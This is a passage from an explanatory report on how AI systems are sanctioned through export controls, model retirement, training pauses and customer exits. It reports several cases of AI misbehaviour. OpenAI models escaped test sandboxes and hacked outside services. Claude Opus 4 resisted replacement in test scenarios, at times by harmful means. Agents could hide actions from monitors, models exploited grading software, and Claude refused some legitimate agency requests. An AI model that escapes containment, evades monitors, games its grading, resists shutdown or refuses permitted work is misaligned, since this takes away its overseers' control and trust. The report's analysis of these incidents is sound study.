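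The order required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. On 26 June, some US organizations received permission to use Mythos 5. The controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days because most customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

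The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Given certain prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government had to judge how much this added to an attacker's abilities.

Anthropic responded by giving the same work to other models. It says that several weaker ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the order removed Fable 5 over a capability that customers could still get from weaker models. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones, and reports that it stops the technique in more than 99% of cases. The Commerce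 Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making Amazon's finding look minor, but its comparison is still the right kind of evidence because it measures what the bypass added to tools already available. If the government's testers thought the old safeguards were that strong, the new classifier alone does not explain why the controls ended. The comparison with weaker models may have mattered more, and so may Anthropic's promises to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

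The settlement also left users worse off, because the new classifier more often blocks harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging and passes them to Opus 4.8. The settlement did very little harm to the model family. Fable 5 remained in service in early December, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists two newer versions, Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

Anthropic has since proposed that developers and governments score such bypasses, known as jailbreaks, on four criteria: how much they let a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack they enable, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone could discover them. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first. A government could use such a scale to compare a jailbreak with existing tools before ordering a suspension, instead of during one.

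### What withdrawal takes when the weights survive

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it about its development and use and records any preferences it expresses about future models, but does not promise to act on them.

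Storing a model is cheap, but keeping it available to the public is expensive. Anthropic says the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. A retired model normally stops running, and software that still calls it gets an error. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way on 30 November 2026 and has scheduled Claude Opus 4.5's retirement for 22 January 2027. It gives at least 60 days' notice. Outside researchers can no longer compare a retired model with its successors, which makes it harder to check whether the newer models are better. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the promise to preserve weights as going further than anything he had seen from other AI companies, but wanted a practical way to keep past models accessible.

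Preserving a model's weights lets the developer reverse a mistaken withdrawal. Otherwise, it changes little about withdrawal as a form of selection, because stored weights pass on no traits unless the developer uses them again. It does weaken deterrence, because a system that wanted to continue would lose less by being switched off.

Anthropic regards this as an advantage. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left no ethical option, it took harmful actions to avoid shutdown. Whatever explains this behaviour, it counts against treating AI systems as indifferent to withdrawal when planning for safety, though it does not establish that the model cared what happened to it. A developer that can truthfully promise storage instead of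 deletion may give a model less reason to resist. Anthropic also cites users' attachment to old models, their value for research and, most speculatively, the models' own welfare.

Anthropic did more than store Claude Opus 3 when it retired the model on 5 January 2026. It kept the model available to paying users of its chatbot, and to software developers on request. The model had expressed interest in sharing its "musings" in its interview, so the company also gave it a blog. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company kept the model available partly because it interested researchers and partly because users loved its character. The company has made no such commitment for its other models. OpenAI also brought back GPT-4o after its first withdrawal because users were fond of it. Being likeable may therefore protect a model from retirement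 even if its work is no better than its successor's.

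## Compute: the training pauses of 2026

A developer can withdraw a model it has already built, or act earlier by withholding the compute needed to train a new one. OpenAI and Anthropic both withheld compute from their own future models in 2026. OpenAI stopped training twice after its models had got out of restricted environments. Anthropic postponed a training run, although it said nothing had gone wrong.

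### The August pause at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then decided job by job what could resume.

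A second concern arose on 7 August, when OpenAI concluded that Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules on dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The finding concerned Astra's capabilities, as the model had taken no part in the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI company had slowed one of its own models over cyber risks.

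OpenAI gave both reasons on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. The interruption therefore lasted longer than two weeks. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said that "we are very far from everything running back to normal", Forkast reports. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, says the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

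Before a job could resume, it had to meet new requirements, many of which concerned the model's surroundings. Jobs that execute code written by a model needed stronger isolation from the internet and from other systems. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, all reinforcement learning and testing with tools needed software that monitors the model's internal activity and its actions. If this software detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should stop the job. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring, which will continue long after the pause, uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

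OpenAI also required stronger evidence that its models behave as intended, but its results conflict with those of the British government's AI Security Institute. The company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the July attack and added decoys, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In the institute's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both teams tested the models without their usual safeguards. The results may differ because a model can behave better in one situation than in another. But OpenAI had strengthened Astra's training after the July attack, so a test modelled on that attack was probably the one Astra was most likely to pass.

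### The September pause

In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, so it began little more than three weeks after the large run had restarted under the new requirements. It also covered more than the August pause, since The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. During the pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

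To decide when to resume training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training. It reported that it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing. This is a modest standard, because it allows routes that are difficult to exploit. The finding also depends on the agents having searched as hard as they could and reported everything they found.

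On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, described weaknesses they had found in a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, they had not verified this. So when training resumed, the public evidence that it was safe came mainly from OpenAI and its models.

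The company later said that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026), but it gave no figure.

### What else a pause stops

A training pause is an even coarser sanction than a pea plant's on a nodule that contains both good and idle strains. People who study a model's faults need to run it, often in the same research clusters and with the same tools as the people trying to make it more capable, so OpenAI's August rules interrupted safety research too. The company reduced the damage by moving safety and alignment jobs to the new, more secure environments first. In September it stopped internal use of its frontier models, which also stopped much of the work that might have explained their behaviour.

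The loss also fell partly on the wrong models. The August pause held up Astra, which had not attacked anyone, while customers could still use OpenAI's existing products. OpenAI's defence is that the safeguards on those products would have prevented the July attack, which it believes because of tests it ran afterwards. That may justify leaving the products on sale, but the pause still didn't penalise the models that had misbehaved.

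A pause also does not favour one kind of model over another, because it delays every run in the queue. If the developer changes nothing, the same runs later produce the same models. But OpenAI improved the reward models that detect unsafe behaviour, trained its models to be more honest about their actions, and tried to reduce their tendency to exploit weaknesses in the software that grades them. These changes can make a bad trait rarer in the next generation. The pause gave OpenAI time to make them, and perhaps also a reason, since the affected jobs had to meet the new standard before staff could restart them.

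### Anthropic's delay: sanction or precaution?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers now needed to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data) of its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not then satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research meant to make later models more capable.

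*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He says that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, caused the delay. A model Anthropic had not begun to train could not have contributed badly, so the delay could only be a sanction on its predecessors.

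Some evidence supports that reading. Asking for better alignment implies that the existing models fell short. Amodei had also argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that companies should slow capability growth so that risk prevention could keep up. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind: the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build AI. Anthropic's own models had also gained unauthorized access to other systems that summer. His denial covers the immediate cause of the delay, but the year's incidents are still part of the background.

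However, *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, notes that Anthropic had disclosed the delay on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, and had given its purpose as better protection against theft of the model's weights. That reason would hold even if every earlier Claude model had behaved faultlessly, because thieves would still want the weights. On balance, the delay was a precaution, while OpenAI's September pause was a response to conduct and its August pause was partly a precaution and partly a response to conduct.

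A precaution has an advantage where people cannot judge AI work well, because nobody has to decide which model deserves it. For the same reason, it does not reward a model or its developer for good behaviour.

Outsiders cannot easily establish how much Anthropic gave up. Nobody outside the company had seen the original November date, as Tech Trenches points out, and nobody outside will see pretraining begin. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. But even Tech Trenches believes that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also gave up some of its capabilities staff, moving dozens of engineers to safety and security, with more than 100 further staff to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and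 a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and wants a much longer slowdown. His *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) cites the group's model, which estimates that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Competitors might notice a model released six weeks late, but dangerous capabilities would arrive at nearly the same date because the company's research continues in the meantime. Amodei acknowledges that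 Anthropic's smaller experiments will make up part of the lost time.

### The 60-to-90-day waiting period

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a voluntary and much shorter version of a rule that Amodei wants Congress to pass. Under that rule, a company that had trained a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Safety and security work would have a narrow exemption.

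The rule is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better one. Companies already use AI in this work, and The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Amodei's fear is a process in which models build their successors without any human involvement or understanding. A fixed wait has a useful property here, because it matters more as the process speeds up. Suppose that each model takes d days to build the next, and that the law adds a wait of w days:

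time per generation = d + w

If d, the time each generation takes without a wait, is 120 days, a 75-day wait makes each generation take 63% longer. If AI research then cuts d to 14 days, the same wait makes each generation take more than six times as long as it would without the wait. Amodei compares the mechanism to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

This arithmetic overstates the real effect, because the previous model can continue doing research during the wait. In Lifland's model, which includes such complications, a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. He also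 generously assumes that the longer wait applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's wording covers only significant ones. A company could try to avoid the rule by advancing in many small steps.

The exemption makes the rule less coarse than OpenAI's pauses, but someone has to decide what it covers. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful for research. At present Anthropic itself decides whether such work is exempt.

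The waiting period would give people time to examine a model before it shapes the next one, but it would not limit the model to work they can judge. During those 60 to 90 days, the company could still sell the model to customers who rely on its code or advice. Afterwards, the model could do research that nobody had yet learned to check.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training. It could limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, or it could stop models at certain levels of capability until their safeguards catch up. Amodei prefers the second approach. Lifland prefers limits on compute, and expects disputes over blocked models to be unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak. Lifland's case looks stronger if people are poor judges of AI, because an inspector can count chips without knowing whether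 a model is honest. A capability threshold depends on tests that some models can recognize. However, a limit on chips restrains careful and careless developers equally.

### Limiting AI relative to people

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how intelligent AI can become relative to people, which the industry would relax as safety methods and human abilities improved. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far enough beyond their understanding. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first test would be monitorability, which means whether people can see and understand what a model is doing.

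This comes closer than a waiting period to the problem of judging AI work, but the proposed yardstick does not measure that problem. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

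A model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and OpenAI calls the measure its closest approximation to a model's IQ. The company has promised to publish its own results over time. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

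More fundamentally, the scale does not mark the point at which people can no longer check a model's work. That point depends on the task. People can verify some answers they could never have found, such as the factors of a very large number, but they can also miss simple falsehoods, such as the invented earnings figures for a California county. A cap on general intelligence could therefore block work that people can easily check and allow work they cannot.

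Monitorability is a better test, but a narrower one. Monitoring may show that a model stayed within its permissions and did not plan to deceive anyone, without showing whether the resulting proof is correct. OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. UA.News also notes that Altman and Brockman do not explain what role governments would have, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

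### Why outsiders could withhold compute

In every case so far, the company controlled its own chips and decided when to stop. A government that wanted to stop an unwilling company would need some control over its chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explained why such control is possible. Anyone can copy an algorithm or data, but a chip is a physical object that a supplier can withhold. Regulators can count chips and measure their performance. The data centres that train frontier models are also hard to hide, because they are large and use a great deal of electricity.

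The supply of advanced chips also depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. This makes advanced chips a likely chokepoint, at least until a country that lacks them can build its own. Sastry and colleagues warned that badly designed controls could harm privacy and concentrate power in the hands of whoever ran them.

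The United States has used this position against China since October 2022, when it began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips, and it has revised the rules several times since. Amodei wants it to keep the controls in place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills that Amodei supports, called MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security bill would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. That would give individual chips some of the visibility that large data centres already have.

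Export rules govern who may receive a technology, and they give the government no general power to stop an American company from training a model in the United States. The order that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 used export law, but it restricted access to a finished model. The government would need new legislation of the kind Amodei proposes to gain the power to halt domestic training.

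Such a law would also need inspectors inside the companies. An outside observer can see that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it uses, but the same chips can pretrain a new model one week and serve customers the next. To confirm that Anthropic has postponed its training run, an inspector would have to see the company's plans and the records of its computing jobs. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access close to an employee's, and in October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Amodei wants the law to require this of every frontier company.

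## Market exit: the US government's order to stop using Claude and the users who left ChatGPT

Customers can sanction an AI company by refusing to buy from it, even without access to its chips or its models' weights. At the end of February 2026, two groups of customers did so within two days. The US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude after the company refused to drop two restrictions on military use. OpenAI then made an agreement with the Pentagon, and some ChatGPT users deleted the app in protest.

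### The terms in dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without human control. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. The prohibitions existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a particular use.

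Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

The Pentagon held that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, objected that Anthropic had suggested officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He later argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more moderately that a supplier who reserves control over lawful uses of a mission-critical system creates uncertainty for the people who depend on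 it. That concern would apply even if Anthropic had good intentions.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, which implied that Claude was a danger, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions, which implied that Claude was essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days from 5 March (until 1 September) to remove Anthropic's products.

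### How dependence slowed the exit

Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of the order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon took 220 days to stop using it.

Economists use the term "switching costs" for the money, time and risk of changing supplier, apart from the price of the new product. The Pentagon's switching costs were high because Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the defence contractor Palantir that organizes intelligence and helps to identify targets. In March, Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) described plans to spread Maven more widely across the military, even though Maven used Claude to analyse its data. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran the day after Trump's order, so the military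 had to replace a working part of its intelligence system during a war.

Accounts of how the Pentagon replaced Claude conflict. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work and had switched Maven "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, but people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had used Claude as recently as the week before, including in operations against Iran. The BBC report, carried by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, also quotes Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, who said the delay showed that such tools "are not just plug and play". Michael had an interest in describing a smooth transition, and most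 of the BBC's sources were anonymous. In both accounts, the Pentagon was still using Claude after the August deadline.

Dependence may be only part of the reason for the delay. A California judge blocked the orders on 26 March, although the Pentagon could still change suppliers and a separate Pentagon designation stayed in force. Some officials still wanted Anthropic's technology. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported in May that the administration was defending the label while working out how to adopt Mythos, the company's most powerful model.

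The effect of leaving Claude on government work is hard to measure. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief said the change had not hindered operations, but Palantir is the contractor that made the change. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, but blamed the government platform's missing features, so the comparison does not show that Claude was the better model.

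Contractors had less time to adapt. Their trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that customers had ended contracts and that members had to rebuild products containing work done with Claude. Anthropic heard from more than 100 worried business customers. It feared that if the full ban stood, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. Anthropic made these revenue forecasts while trying to prove harm, and the injunction limited the damage.

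Michael has since said that relying on a single model was a mistake for the Pentagon, whichever company supplied it. Keeping several models in use takes more testing and maintenance, but it makes a customer's threat to leave more believable. It also protects the customer if a supplier falls behind or withdraws.

### What the courts decided about the reason

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. The law at issue in California defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect.

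The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, had refused in April to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court gave more weight to the military's control over its AI supply during a war than to one company's financial losses. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The second law covers any person who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority applied this to training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever Anthropic's motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. That reading seems broad enough to cover almost any AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic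 as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. She wrote that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors that use Claude in government work risk breaching their contracts. Lin's ruling against the wider ban remains in effect.

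The government has not left Anthropic entirely. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that the company had opened Mythos 5.2 to vetted public-sector cybersecurity teams through Amazon's cloud for government customers. Some participants in an earlier pilot had reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities in four months, though Anthropic did not publish their severity or how many had been fixed.

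Poor work was probably not the reason for the order. Lin found it undisputed that, outside the negotiations over restrictions, Anthropic had received only positive feedback on Claude from government customers. Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where he issued the ultimatum. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

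There is some evidence on the other side. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. The D.C. Circuit majority also cited past refusals in its ruling. A model that refuses legitimate work contributes less. But Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. The Pentagon's better argument is that a tool is worth less to an army if its supplier might restrict it later. That is a judgment about how Anthropic would behave, and it would apply no matter how good Claude's answers were.

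### The campaign against ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the order against Anthropic. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their subscriptions and delete ChatGPT. Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use, found that US removals of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before. Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend.

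The Sensor Tower figure is a rate of change over one day, so it does not measure how many people left or how many returned. Deleting the app does not cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT in a browser.

In early March, the organizers claimed that, by their own count, more than 1.5 million people had taken part, including people who had signed a pledge or shared the campaign online. Even if all of them had left, they would have made up only about 0.17% of the more than 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported on 27 February or, if all had been paying, 3% of its 50 million subscribers. At the end of March, OpenAI was still reporting more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers, with revenue of $2 billion a month. These totals are rounded, so a million users could have left without changing them, but a mass departure is unlikely.

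The protest may have influenced OpenAI's contract more than its income. Within days, the company announced that it would amend the agreement to rule out domestic surveillance more explicitly. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts also bar using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. These limits sound close to those Anthropic had insisted on, although the exact wording and enforcement may differ. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater".

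Users who left that weekend were responding to the company's conduct. ChatGPT's answers had not suddenly become worse between Friday and Saturday.

### Why buyers may miss poor work

Customers can read about a military contract in the news, but they often can't tell whether an AI system has given them good advice. Michael Darby and Edi Karni described this kind of problem in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Buyers can judge some qualities before a purchase, such as the colour of a coat, and others afterwards, such as the taste of a tinned soup. Darby and Karni added a third kind, credence qualities, which buyers cannot judge even after normal use unless they pay for more information. A patient whose surgeon has removed a healthy appendix may recover as well as one who needed the operation, and never learn that it was unnecessary.

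An AI system can have qualities of all these kinds. Users notice its speed and tone at once, and if a program it wrote crashes, they find out when they run it. Its tax advice may be a credence good for most people, though an accountant could check it.

Suppose a buyer can get 100 answers from either of two AI advisers. Each correct answer is worth $10 and each wrong one costs $20, but the buyer notices only one error in ten and assumes everything else is correct.

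| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers | 90 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 30 |
| True value before price | $700 | $100 |
| Errors the buyer notices | 1 | 3 |
| Apparent value before price | $970 | $910 |
| Price | $100 | $30 |
| Apparent gain | $870 | $880 |
| True gain | $600 | $70 |

The buyer chooses B and ends up $530 worse off than with A. If d is the share of errors that the buyer notices, A's apparent advantage before price is

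d × $600

A costs $70 more, so the buyer chooses it only if d is greater than 70/600, or about 12%. The required share rises if B also flatters the buyer, since people tend to rate flattering advice more highly. If d is below the required share, the buyer penalizes the better adviser by leaving.

### When liability or verification helps

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) sets out when a market can protect buyers who cannot judge the work. In its model, an expert both diagnoses a problem and sells the treatment. The expert can cheat by doing too little, doing too much, or charging for work that was never done. Two of the model's conditions are liability, which means the expert must provide a treatment good enough to solve the problem, and verifiability, which means the buyer can see which treatment the expert provided, even without knowing whether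 it was necessary.

Either verification or liability can be enough for honest service, if buyers have similar needs and stay with the expert who made the diagnosis. For example, suppose a minor repair costs a mechanic $20 and a major one costs $60. If customers can verify which repair was done, the mechanic can charge $30 and $70, earning $10 either way, and has no reason to recommend the wrong one. If customers can't verify the repair but the mechanic is liable for fixing the car, the mechanic can charge one price and will use the cheaper repair whenever it is sufficient. With neither protection, the mechanic gains by doing the minor repair and charging for the major one. Customers who expect this will pay less or stop coming.

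Liability is weaker for AI advice if nobody discovers the error. In the example above, if the seller had to pay $20 for each error the buyer noticed, B would pay $60, although its errors had cost the buyer $600. Damages would have to be ten times higher to make B bear the whole loss. Verifying the work is difficult for a different reason, because a user sees the finished answer but not whether the model did the checking behind it. A record of the model's actions can help, as can tests by somebody independent of the seller.

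The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each Claude model on realistic tasks before approving it, and compared its answers with people's. An ordinary ChatGPT subscriber has no testing department. The Pentagon was therefore much better placed to leave over poor work, but its published reasons concerned Anthropic's terms, Anthropic's public statements and what the company might do in future.

This kind of exit can even make quality harder to judge. Anthropic had told a customer that its product was not reliable enough for one particular use. Buyers of a credence good need such information and may struggle to get it elsewhere. Punishing the company for acting on that warning gives other suppliers a reason not to disclose similar doubts. This argument does not apply to the restriction on surveillance, which rested more on Anthropic's view of democratic values. A government may reasonably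 prefer a supplier that shares its own view.

The two exits also pushed developers in opposite directions. The Pentagon penalized Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use, while the campaigners penalized OpenAI for an agreement whose limits they considered too weak. Both exits gave the companies reasons to reconsider their contracts but little reason to make their models' answers more accurate.

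## Judging AI-written code: productivity trials and open-source maintainers

Studies of AI coding tools disagree about how much the tools help, partly because the researchers measured different things. They disagree even though code should be easier to judge than most AI work, since a program runs or crashes, automated tests catch many mistakes, and the people who use AI to write code are often experts. Open-source projects also let anyone read, use and offer changes to their code. Their maintainers can usually tell a good contribution from a bad one, but they don't have time to check them all.

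### METR's two trials

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, which took about two hours each. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

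The researchers measured the change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer when AI was allowed. At those rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take 143 minutes with it, while the developers would believe it had taken 96. Economics experts had forecast a 39% saving, and machine learning experts 38%.

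The slowdown figure is based on times the developers reported for each task. They knew how long a task had taken with AI, but not how long it would have taken without it. If a manager had asked them whether to keep paying for the tool, they would have sincerely given the wrong answer.

The result is now dated. Becker and colleagues warned that it might not apply to other settings or later models, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, while the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits.

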